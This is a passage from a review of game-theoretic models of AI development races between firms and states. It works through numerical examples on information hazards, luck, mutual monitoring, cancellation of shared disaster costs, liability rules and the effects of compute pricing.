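Which effect is larger depends on μ, the range of capabilities. As μ grows, races between two weak teams become rare much faster than close races do. At e = 1 and μ = 10, only 4 percent of races have two teams weak enough to cut safety under private information, but 19 percent have teams close enough to cut it under public information. The overall risk is about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information.

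With two teams, the formulas imply that openness raises the risk by at most about 15 percentage points compared with private information, and by that much only when enmity is 1 and μ is a little above 3.

### What luck changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the same three cases for two states in a race that luck can decide. Under public information, luck makes the most difference to nearly tied states. Without luck, any cut in safety, however small, wins a tied race, so two equal states cut until they have no precautions left. With luck, a small cut improves a state's odds only slightly. Their equilibrium conditions imply that tied states choose a safety level of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1, where m is decisiveness.

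The next table applies those conditions to two states with an enmity of 0.9 that know each other's capabilities.

| | Risk without luck | Risk if m = 10 | Risk if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capabilities | 100% | 78% | 56% |
| One state ahead by 0.5 | 44% | 53% | 41% |

When one state is well ahead, luck leads both states to take more precautions, but it also lets the state behind, which is less careful, sometimes win, and this partly offsets the gain in safety. When the states are level, only the extra precautions matter, and the risk falls sharply.

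Under private information, states never learn that they are level, so they never race as hard as states that know they are. More luck still reduces the risk, but more slowly than under public information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6. The two conditions are closely matched in this example, since Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck put the risk at about 49 percent under both.

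The later model therefore confirms only part of the 2013 result. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that know only their own, but publishing everyone's capabilities is a hazard only in fairly decisive races. At the threshold of 6, luck still has some effect in close contests, since a state with a lead of 0.1 would win 65 percent of the time. Luck has little effect when one of two equally capable states drops half its precautions and the other drops none, because the less cautious state would win 95 percent of the time.

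Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify. They expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. By that reasoning, a developer is in a decisive race (high m) if it expects to reach advanced AI mainly by enlarging its current systems, but not if it thinks a conceptual breakthrough is still missing.

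They conclude that states should share information about capabilities early in a race and keep it private near the end. This would be difficult to arrange. Rivals who have spent years inspecting each other's work will still have a good idea of who is ahead after the inspections stop, and stopping them abruptly might suggest that somebody is close to finishing.

### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

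Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with races between states. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

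The American reaction after 1961 doesn't fit this account well. The United States knew by then that it was well ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The model is about how carefully a country builds its missiles, and the number it builds is poor evidence of that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as their example of a close race in public view. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried and reached orbit less than four months later. This case fits the model better because a rival's visible success led directly to haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, however, that the space race was probably less risky than many others.

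Their example of a close race that stayed hidden is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. But South Africa was never close to the two superpowers, and its secrecy was also meant to avoid isolation and retaliation. Their last example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that most states without nuclear weapons know they are too far behind to catch up, so they accept peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing. But the treaty also rewards restraint, and states that break it risk retaliation, so the visible gap is only one possible reason they don't race.

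The wartime atomic bomb project provides evidence on both sides. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about a rival might have removed his reason for supporting the project. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

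### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals might be better off keeping their capabilities secret in races with high enmity or a high μ, but add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's latest model, firms may find it harder to sustain a safe pace the longer they can hide their internal progress, although that result concerns observing a rival's actions rather than its capabilities.

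The information-hazard models leave out agreements, so information affects only how hard the teams compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that where agreements are possible, states could use information to make their restraint depend on each other's behaviour.

At e = 1 and μ = 3, the risk is 15 percent with private information and 30 percent with public information. If openness might lead to an agreement on full safety, and no agreement is possible without it, a rough calculation shows that openness reduces the overall risk when the chance of agreement is above 50 percent. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, openness is safer even without an agreement. The information hazard is therefore a weak argument against transparency between rivals who have a good chance of agreeing, and a stronger one between bitter enemies who do not.

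Rivals also have reasons for secrecy that these models omit. In the models, disclosure reveals capabilities without changing them, but real disclosures can help a rival catch up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that AI companies increasingly withhold how much computing power they used to create their main AI models, because the figure would help competitors and other countries judge how much they would need to spend to match them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says that a leading state may refuse to cooperate even on safety for fear of losing its lead. In the public-information model, a smaller lead also means less safety, so concern for safety can also be a reason to protect a lead.

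A compromise is to inform a regulator but not the rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, suggests that mandatory transparency could be valuable even if only government officials received the information. Officials could then check each developer's precautions, while each developer would still know only its own capability. This depends on keeping the information secure. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, warns that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that companies may stop volunteering information if they lose trust in an institute.

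If a regulator announced when one developer was far ahead, in order to calm the race, and said nothing when developers were close, developers who understood the policy would take silence to mean that the race was close. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a related problem in a game between an attacker and a defender. An AI system that knows something about the defender can leave the defender worse off, because the system will have an incentive to reveal what it knows unless it has committed to silence beforehand. A regulator would similarly need to commit in advance to publishing no comparisons, including reassuring ones. It could still publish whether each developer had met a fixed safety standard, as long as the results revealed little about who was ahead.

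## Can rivals who watch each other slow down without enforcement?

Unlike the teams in a one-shot model, real developers make decisions over years and can react to one another. A firm may be willing to slow down if it expects its rival to notice and do the same. In two papers, Fudenberg and Koh study when that expectation is enough to slow both firms without a treaty or regulator.

### How far two firms go before they stop

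In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that has stopped still earns profits, but less if its rival continues. The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. It is as if the disaster would happen at some unknown level of technology, so only advancing past the highest level reached so far could trigger it.

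Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. Another week of progress would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but would also risk a disaster that wipes them all out. The firm should stop when that percentage equals the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster during the week. Its discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of profits.

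In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows by 30 percent a year as its own technology improves. (All yearly rates in this section compound continuously, and the year is only an illustrative unit of time.) Two level firms each have half the market, and a firm with a one-year lead has 73 percent. When the firms are level, pulling ahead also raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of 50 percent a year, so its total gain from advancing is 80 percent a year. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, so it matches that gain after ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 years.

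If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past this point. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by backward induction, which means working out what would happen last and reasoning back from it. If one firm stops permanently at 3.5 years, the hazard from then on outweighs the other firm's gain from advancing, so the other stops immediately. The first firm therefore knows that stopping will end the race. If it continued, the best it could hope for is that its rival stays where it is, and even then the extra profit would not justify the danger. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each stop leaves a smaller group facing the same decision.

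The frontier also always reaches at least the point where a firm whose rival never started would stop, because the last firm to stop has at least as much to gain from advancing as that firm would. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example and to two milder contests.

| Market share with a one-year lead | Lower limit on the frontier | Both firms stop at | Risk of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
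| 50% (a lead has no effect) | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 62% | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 58% |
| 73% | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 78% |

In all three contests, the firms would do best if both stopped after one year. In the last row, each firm's expected profit would then be about 45 percent higher than in equilibrium. But if only one firm stopped after a year, its rival would continue alone until about 2.3 years and take 79 percent of the market. Perfect observation therefore limits the race but does not make it safe. If a lead matters even more than in the last row, the firms may stop at different times, both before the upper limit.

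### When news of a stop arrives late

The backward-induction argument depends on the rival seeing the stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of the stop takes a random time to arrive. Until it does, the firm that has stopped loses customers to a rival that keeps advancing, and the disaster can still happen.

Suppose a race has already reached the point where each firm would stop if it knew the other had. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 25 percent, the hazard rate λ is 60 percent and the discount rate r is 30 percent. For every $1 million of current yearly profit, a firm can expect $3.33 million if both stop now, and 1/(r + λ − α + β), or $1.54 million, if both race forever. It can expect only $0.87 million if it stops but its rival never finds out and keeps racing.

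Stopping first is worth $1.62 million if the news takes two years on average, slightly more than racing for ever. With a longer delay it is worth less, and it stops being worthwhile when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 2.3 years in this example. If the delay is longer than that, endless racing is self-enforcing. Each firm keeps going because the other will, and disaster is certain to come eventually. This is only the worst equilibrium, however, and others in which both firms stop still exist.

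How much slow news matters depends largely on how patient the firms are. In the paper's own illustration, λ is 100 percent and r is 10 percent, with the same α and β. Endless racing is then self-enforcing only if the news takes more than 15 years on average, even though the disaster would arrive after one year on average. A patient firm has so much to gain from ending the race that it will accept a long wait for its rival to respond.

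Even when rivals detect each other's moves fast enough, each firm has a reason to delay stopping, because the second to stop ends up with the better technology. Both may therefore keep racing for a while, each hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case the standoff carries the technology past the perfect-observation limit by an amount that is, on average, at most roughly proportional to the detection delay. A firm that outlasts its rival by a few days gains little, so it isn't willing to risk a disaster for long.

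### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop once stopping was in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, perhaps because its leader dismisses the risk or cares only about winning. Each firm believes with probability p that its rival is rational. A firm's willingness to stop now depends on p as well as on how quickly news arrives.

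Such a race can end with both firms stopping at the same moment, each without proof that the other is doing so, or with one firm stopping first and hoping that the other follows. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, a firm that stops loses $0.67 million compared with racing if its rival never stops. If its rival is rational and stops at the same moment, the firm gains $0.37 million compared with racing on until it sees proof. Stopping together is worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.67/0.37, or p is at least 64 percent. A firm that stops first gains only $0.08 million if its rival is rational, so it needs to be about 90 percent sure that it is.

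This gives three zones of trust:

- If p is below 64 percent, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- Between 64 and 90 percent, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above 90 percent, endless racing is no longer self-enforcing. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises, to at most 21 percent when p is 95 percent and below 1 percent when p is 99 percent.

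Faster news makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to keep racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. The next table shows the result for firms that think their rival is 60 percent likely to be rational. The middle columns give the expected gain or loss per $1 million of current yearly profit.

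| Average delay | Stopping together, compared with waiting for proof | Stopping first, compared with racing for ever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | +$0.04 million | −$0.40 million | Both stop, or both race for ever |
| 2 years | −$0.05 million | −$0.22 million | Both race for ever |
| 6 months | −$0.18 million | +$0.27 million | A firm may stop first and the other follow |

Cutting the delay from four years to two removes the only equilibrium in which the firms stop. At this level of trust, endless racing is the only outcome for delays between about one and three years, so a fairly good inspection system could be worse than a poor one. With a six-month delay, two rational firms race forever at most a quarter of the time. Tan similarly reports that verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end.

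The zones describe when rational firms would stop, but disaster can still happen within them. If each firm has a 60 percent chance of being rational, both are rational 36 percent of the time. In the other 64 percent, at least one firm is reckless and never stops, which in this example makes disaster certain however well the rational firms coordinate. In the paper's illustration, the lower trust threshold is about 9 percent when the news takes two years to arrive. At that level, at least one firm would be reckless more than 99 percent of the time. Better detection can help rational firms respond to each other, but someone has to restrain reckless firms by other means.

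### Slowing down to a safe pace

A firm that can only stop for good has to give up all further progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead let each firm choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness. It rises at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of full speed, which the firms can't influence. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with its distance above the threshold. Even if both firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the more advanced one.

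The paper compares a racing profile, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are moderately above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. A firm that is behind always races. The firm ahead may race a little further, but if safety is close enough, it then slows down or pauses until its rival catches up.

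Suppose that α, β and r are the same as before, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. If both firms speed up from the safe pace to full speed, their profits grow faster by

(1 − g)(α − β),

which is 12.5 percent a year. If the hazard is lower than that, both firms do better by racing, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing permanently. A firm at the threshold can race and get at least what joint racing would give it, whatever its rival does.

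If the hazard is higher than 12.5 percent, both firms would rather pace, and pacing is an equilibrium. But racing is an equilibrium too until the hazard exceeds

(1 − g)α,

or 25 percent a year. This is the growth in its own profits that a leading firm gives up when it slows to the safe pace beside a rival that keeps racing. The rival's progress costs the leader the same either way, so β drops out. Above 25 percent, the leader prefers a spell of safety even though its rival is catching up, and the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

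| Hazard above the safety threshold | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | Yes | No |
| 12.5% to 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 25% | No | Yes |

If the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the threshold the same value. The two cutoffs then have the same form.

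These cutoffs matter to the public because the firms count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, two racing firms would have a 39 percent chance of causing a disaster within five years, yet neither would agree to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would pace under a wider range of conditions.

At a hazard of 15 percent a year, a firm can expect $5.71 million from always keeping to the safe pace and $5 million from always racing, per $1 million of current yearly profit. Firms can sustain the safe pace with the grim trigger from Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, in which both race forever once either departs from that pace.

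The firms can't wait too long before they slow down. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause while safety catches up, and they face the same hazard during the pause. In this example a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about six months. Two firms that have raced past the threshold for longer than that would rather keep racing, even though they would have kept to the safe pace if they had started at it.

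Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the safe pace is closer to full speed, so firms give up less growth by keeping to it. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs fall from 12.5 and 25 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent. Faster safety progress has less effect when the hazard rises steadily from zero instead of jumping at the threshold. Racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close the pace of safety progress, g, comes to full speed.

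Patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard grows as the race goes on. A patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a long race. If the hazard is constant, later dangers are no worse than early ones, and the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate.

At the 15 percent hazard, the paper's conditions hold for a riskier bargain in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold and both expect more profit than from safe pacing. An agreement between competitors could therefore be stable and good for both while exposing the public to danger that pacing would have avoided.

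### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the pacing model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, after which the firm deploys it and its rival sees it. Only deployed capabilities bring profits or create danger. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race in secret during that time, and when its rival responds, the firm already has a lead that the rival can't close.

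The longest lag that still allows pacing is the one at which a secret race would be worth exactly as much as keeping to the safe pace. With the same numbers as before, and safety advancing at half of full speed, the formula gives:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | None |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 1.2 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
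| 25% or more | Any lag |

When the danger is only just enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a few months of secrecy can break the agreement. When the danger is at the top of the range, each firm would keep to the safe pace even if it could never catch the other cheating. The firms could shorten the delay in detecting cheating by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, inside each company.

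If the evaluator reported only to the government, the threat that sustains pacing in this model would disappear, because a firm can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. The government would then have to punish breaches, which would be a form of enforcement. As a middle course, the evaluator could tell the rivals only whether each firm had kept to the agreed pace.

### Why watching helps here and hurts in the one-shot model

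In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing who is ahead can make the race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that more visibility makes pacing easier to sustain. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information used at different times.

In the one-shot model, learning that a rival is close only makes teams compete harder, because no team can offer restraint in return for restraint. In the dynamic models, seeing a rival's behaviour can restrain firms, but only because they can still respond to it. If a firm stops or slows down, its rival can reward it by doing the same, and if it speeds up, it will soon face a faster competitor.

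Openness isn't always good in a long race. In *Racing to Ruin*, improving detection can at first undermine an early stop, as the table for 60 percent trust showed. The pacing model doesn't have this problem because neither firm doubts that the other is rational, and neither has to make an irreversible move. A firm that slows down and finds that its rival hasn't can speed up again.

In practice, it is also hard to reveal a firm's pace without revealing its capability. In the pacing model, a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so anyone who can check its pace soon knows its capability too. If the agreement then breaks down, the rivals still know each other's capabilities, and that knowledge makes a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

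### Unequal rivals and disputed danger

Both papers assume two firms with the same profit function, top speed and view of the hazard. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms, but the zones of trust apply only to two. Additional firms would probably make trust harder to achieve, because one reckless firm is enough to keep the danger going. If each firm is 90 percent likely to be rational, the chance that all of them are is 81 percent with two firms and 59 percent with five.

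Disagreement about the danger is enough to make the backward induction fail, even if everyone is rational. In the market-share example, suppose one firm believes the hazard at every stage is half what the other believes it is. If the more worried firm stopped at 3.5 years, the other would continue alone, because by its own estimate it would do best to stop at about 4.4 years. Stopping would no longer end the race, which was the worried firm's reason to stop.

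Real firms would also learn about the hazard over time. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard at every stage, so unlike the firms in Choi and colleagues' model, they have no reason to wait and learn from a rival's release. Both papers also leave out the possibility that each year without a disaster might persuade firms that the danger is smaller than they had feared, giving them a reason to go faster.

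The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger ending when development does. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that remains after both firms stop. Stopping then avoids only the increase in the hazard, so a firm continues until its proportional gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing. In the market-share example, with the paper's discount rate of 10 percent, that expression never reaches 40 percent, while the gain for two level firms stays at 80 percent, so there is no upper limit. This matters for AI because a dangerous model could still be stolen or misused after its developer had stopped building new ones.

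Luck also makes mutual monitoring harder. In the pacing model, a firm moves ahead of the agreed pace only if it chooses to. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge advances partly by chance, so the rival that is behind may suddenly overtake the leader. If two firms had agreed to pace and this happened, the one left behind couldn't tell from capabilities alone whether its rival had cheated or made a breakthrough. If the firms had threatened to race for ever after any departure from the agreed pace, a breakthrough could then set off the race the threat was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the firms would need to monitor the inputs to development, such as computing power and staff, as well as the resulting capabilities.

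## Do a worse disaster or cheaper safety make rivals more careful?

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a high enough hazard makes the leading firm slow down even if its rival keeps racing. Tan, however, argues that the size of a shared disaster does not affect rivals that are already racing to deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a safety advance can make a disaster more likely.

### Why the disaster drops out of the decision

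Tan models two players, such as the United States and China, that are each able to deploy AGI and must decide when. The first to deploy is the leader. It pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gains a technology worth V, less a share S that goes to the follower. Tan expects S to be close to zero. The system is safe with probability π, which rises the longer the players spend on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, the size of the disaster. Their expected payoffs are:

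- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following, just as it did in the two-choice game when the rival was sure to race. Leading is better by

(1 − 2S)πV − I,

so each player wants to deploy first as soon as V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π]. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

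Suppose V is 10, D is 100, deploying costs 1, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe and the winner takes everything. The leader's expected payoff is −2 (9 − 10 − 1) and the follower's is −10. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Raising D to 1,000 lowers these payoffs to −92 and −100, but leading is still better by 8.

A player with no rival would deploy only if its own expected payoff was above zero, which requires V to exceed

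[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values between the two thresholds, where each player deploys to stop the other from deploying first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. A planner acting for both players would set an even higher threshold, because it would count the disaster's harm to both. The table varies D and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Size of disaster D | Rivals race to deploy if V exceeds | A lone player would deploy if V exceeds | Deployment benefits the pair if V exceeds |
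|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112 | 223 |

A larger disaster doesn't change the point at which the players deploy, but it widens the suicide region because more of those deployments have a negative expected value.

A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are already in this region because both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more. Tan also places the current race there, but he doesn't estimate V, D or π. He points out that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of disaster. But governments that didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

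### When the disaster counts again

The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, and that the rival's system will be just as dangerous. The first assumption fails in nuclear deterrence, which Tan uses as a comparison. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike preserves the status quo, so waiting is worth 0 instead of −(1 − π)D. The disaster then lowers only the payoff from attacking, so the worse it is, the more a country must expect to gain before it attacks.

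Many races probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that if a player holds back, its rival deploys with probability k, and otherwise nobody does. With a winner-take-all prize, the player deploys only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − k)(1 − π)D] / π.

When D is 100, this threshold is 1.1 if the rival is certain to deploy, 2.2 if it is 90 percent likely to, and 6.7 if it is 50 percent likely to. For a technology worth 10, holding back is better if the rival is less than 20 percent likely to deploy. The risk of disaster gives a player reason to hold back only to the extent that holding back might prevent it.

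This explains why Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough shared cost can make restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the countries in their model choose before the race begins and those in his are already racing. But the shared cost also cancels in their model when a country is sure that its rival will accelerate. Timing matters mainly because it affects what each side expects of the other. A race already under way can still stop if a halt by one side brings a halt by the other, as it does in *Racing to Ruin*. Tan also allows that a leader can weigh the disaster as a lone player would if it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time.

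The assumption of equal danger fails when a player's own precautions change the total risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful winner is less likely to cause a disaster, so a worse disaster makes every team more careful. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, μ is 0.15 and neither of two teams knows anyone's capability. The risk of disaster is 85 percent if a disaster is worth −10, but 17.5 percent if it is worth −100. The expected loss from disaster still roughly doubles, because the disaster is ten times as bad.

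Greater danger can also speed up a race if each side thinks it is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Each then sees an extra advantage in leading, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the believed difference in the probability of safety. When D is 100, a difference of one percentage point is worth 1, which equals the whole cost of deployment, and the threshold falls to zero. If a player instead thinks its rival is five points safer, the threshold rises to 6.7. Tan sees the saviour's reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

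Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The accident would raise each side's estimate of D, which cancels out, and might strengthen the saviour premium. But Tan overlooks that an accident might also change k. If both governments were visibly frightened, each might think the other less likely to deploy, and D would no longer cancel out.

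Root extends his one-shot game between the United States and China by adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition therefore doesn't help his two countries as it can help those in Abraham and colleagues' model. But when he adds cumulative risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, he finds that they could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This may be because each new system and each new owner adds to the danger, so a country that holds back removes its own contribution even if its rival carries on.

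### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the leader, so that it doesn't cancel. If the leader must pay an amount P when its system proves unsafe, the threshold in a winner-take-all race becomes

[I + (1 − π)P] / π.

This matches the planner's threshold when P is 2D, because the penalty has to equal the combined losses of both players. Tan calls this the double liability rule. A penalty of D would be enough to prevent deployments that a lone player would avoid.

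Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that nobody would be left to collect it after an existential one. So he suggests that developers deposit money in advance, through catastrophe bonds or an escrow account, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This would require much less money than his formula implies, because in the formula the leader pays only if its system is unsafe, which is 10 percent likely in the example with D at 100. Losing a deposit of 20 for certain would deter it as much as a 10 percent chance of paying 200. The scheme would still depend on a certifier that could tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

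The other change is to share the prize. In the same example, giving the follower 25 percent only raises the threshold from 1.1 to 2.2, and giving it 40 percent raises the threshold to 5.6. The suicide region closes when the follower's share reaches

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is about 48 percent. The shares must be almost equal because the cost of deploying is the only thing that makes a player prefer to follow. Partial sharing does more in the windfall-clause model, where firms can respond by choosing any level of safety. With a fully equal split in Tan's model, neither player would ever want to go first. Tan thinks it better to err in this direction, since the benefits lost through delay are limited and a catastrophe might not be.

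### When a safety advance is spent on speed

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which researchers call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how competition can make this effect large enough to outweigh the gain in safety.

In the model, two states each have a knowledge level from one to three, which can rise over time. A state that reaches level three can win without danger. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build. A state at level two can also deploy a less capable version that it understands better, which is less likely to win or to cause a shared disaster.

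One of the paper's examples has a leader at level two, a laggard at level one and an enmity of 0.3. Each deployment of the leader's less capable version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The table shows the results of applying the model's rules at different levels of risk for the most capable version. Where there are several equilibria, it shows the safest.

| Risk of the most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
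|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the less capable version. | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the less capable version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most capable version. | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most capable version from the start. | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

A safety advance that cuts the risk of the most capable version from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Even if that risk falls to 6 percent, a disaster is still more likely than it was at 22 percent. In the second row, the leader starts to deploy early, although its less capable version is no safer than before. It expects both states to take larger risks if the laggard catches up, so it tries to win before that happens.

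Anything the laggard deploys is at the limit of its knowledge, so it faces the full risk, while the leader can match the laggard's performance at a risk of only 5 percent. In this example, the laggard holds back until the full risk falls below about 17 percent, and then both states race. The paper suggests that other countries might reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but it cautions that reducing enmity between the two states may work better.

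Once states are using their most capable versions, every safety advance lowers the risk, as in the last three rows. Bitter enemies are more likely to be doing this, so safety research is more reliably useful between them. Less hostile rivals hold back more, and a safety advance can lead them to hold back less, so it has to be larger before it lowers the risk. The same reversal occurs with private setbacks, because the reward for winning still tempts states to use a more capable version once it becomes safer.

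The paper's practical example is fully autonomous weapons. When it appeared in 2022, major military powers were holding back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial safety improvement might persuade governments to deploy the weapons while they were still dangerous. The paper therefore suggests that researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings until these would reduce the risk substantially, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. The second option seems better, because researchers who withhold a finding need to know that states are still holding back. If they are wrong, states will deploy the dangerous version without the safety research.

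### What cheaper computing power does

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. They measure safety as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

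The effect of a price change depends on three numbers. If a developer devotes 1 percent more computing power to safety, its safety rises by α percent, and if it devotes 1 percent more to performance, its performance rises by β percent. Each 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by θ percent, because more capable systems may be harder to make safe. A high θ means a high "safety tax", a term the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values.

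If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price cut leads a developer to double its spending on both safety and performance. Performance rises by 41 percent. If θ is 2, the extra performance halves the odds of safety and the extra safety work recovers only part of the loss, so the odds fall by 29 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. A tax on computing power would therefore reduce the risk in the first example and increase it in the second.

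Nobody knows which case applies to advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew larger. That finding is about chat assistants, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to prevent a catastrophe.

The next table uses the same model to show how developers respond to a worse disaster and to cheaper safety. It covers two identical developers, each of which can cause a disaster, in the borderline case where θ is 1 and the price of computing power has no effect. The prize is worth 1.

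| Harm to each developer from a disaster, beyond losing the prize | Effectiveness of safety work | Share of computing power spent on safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 28% | 26% |
| 1 | Baseline | 52% | 17% |
| 1 | Doubled | 37% | 12% |

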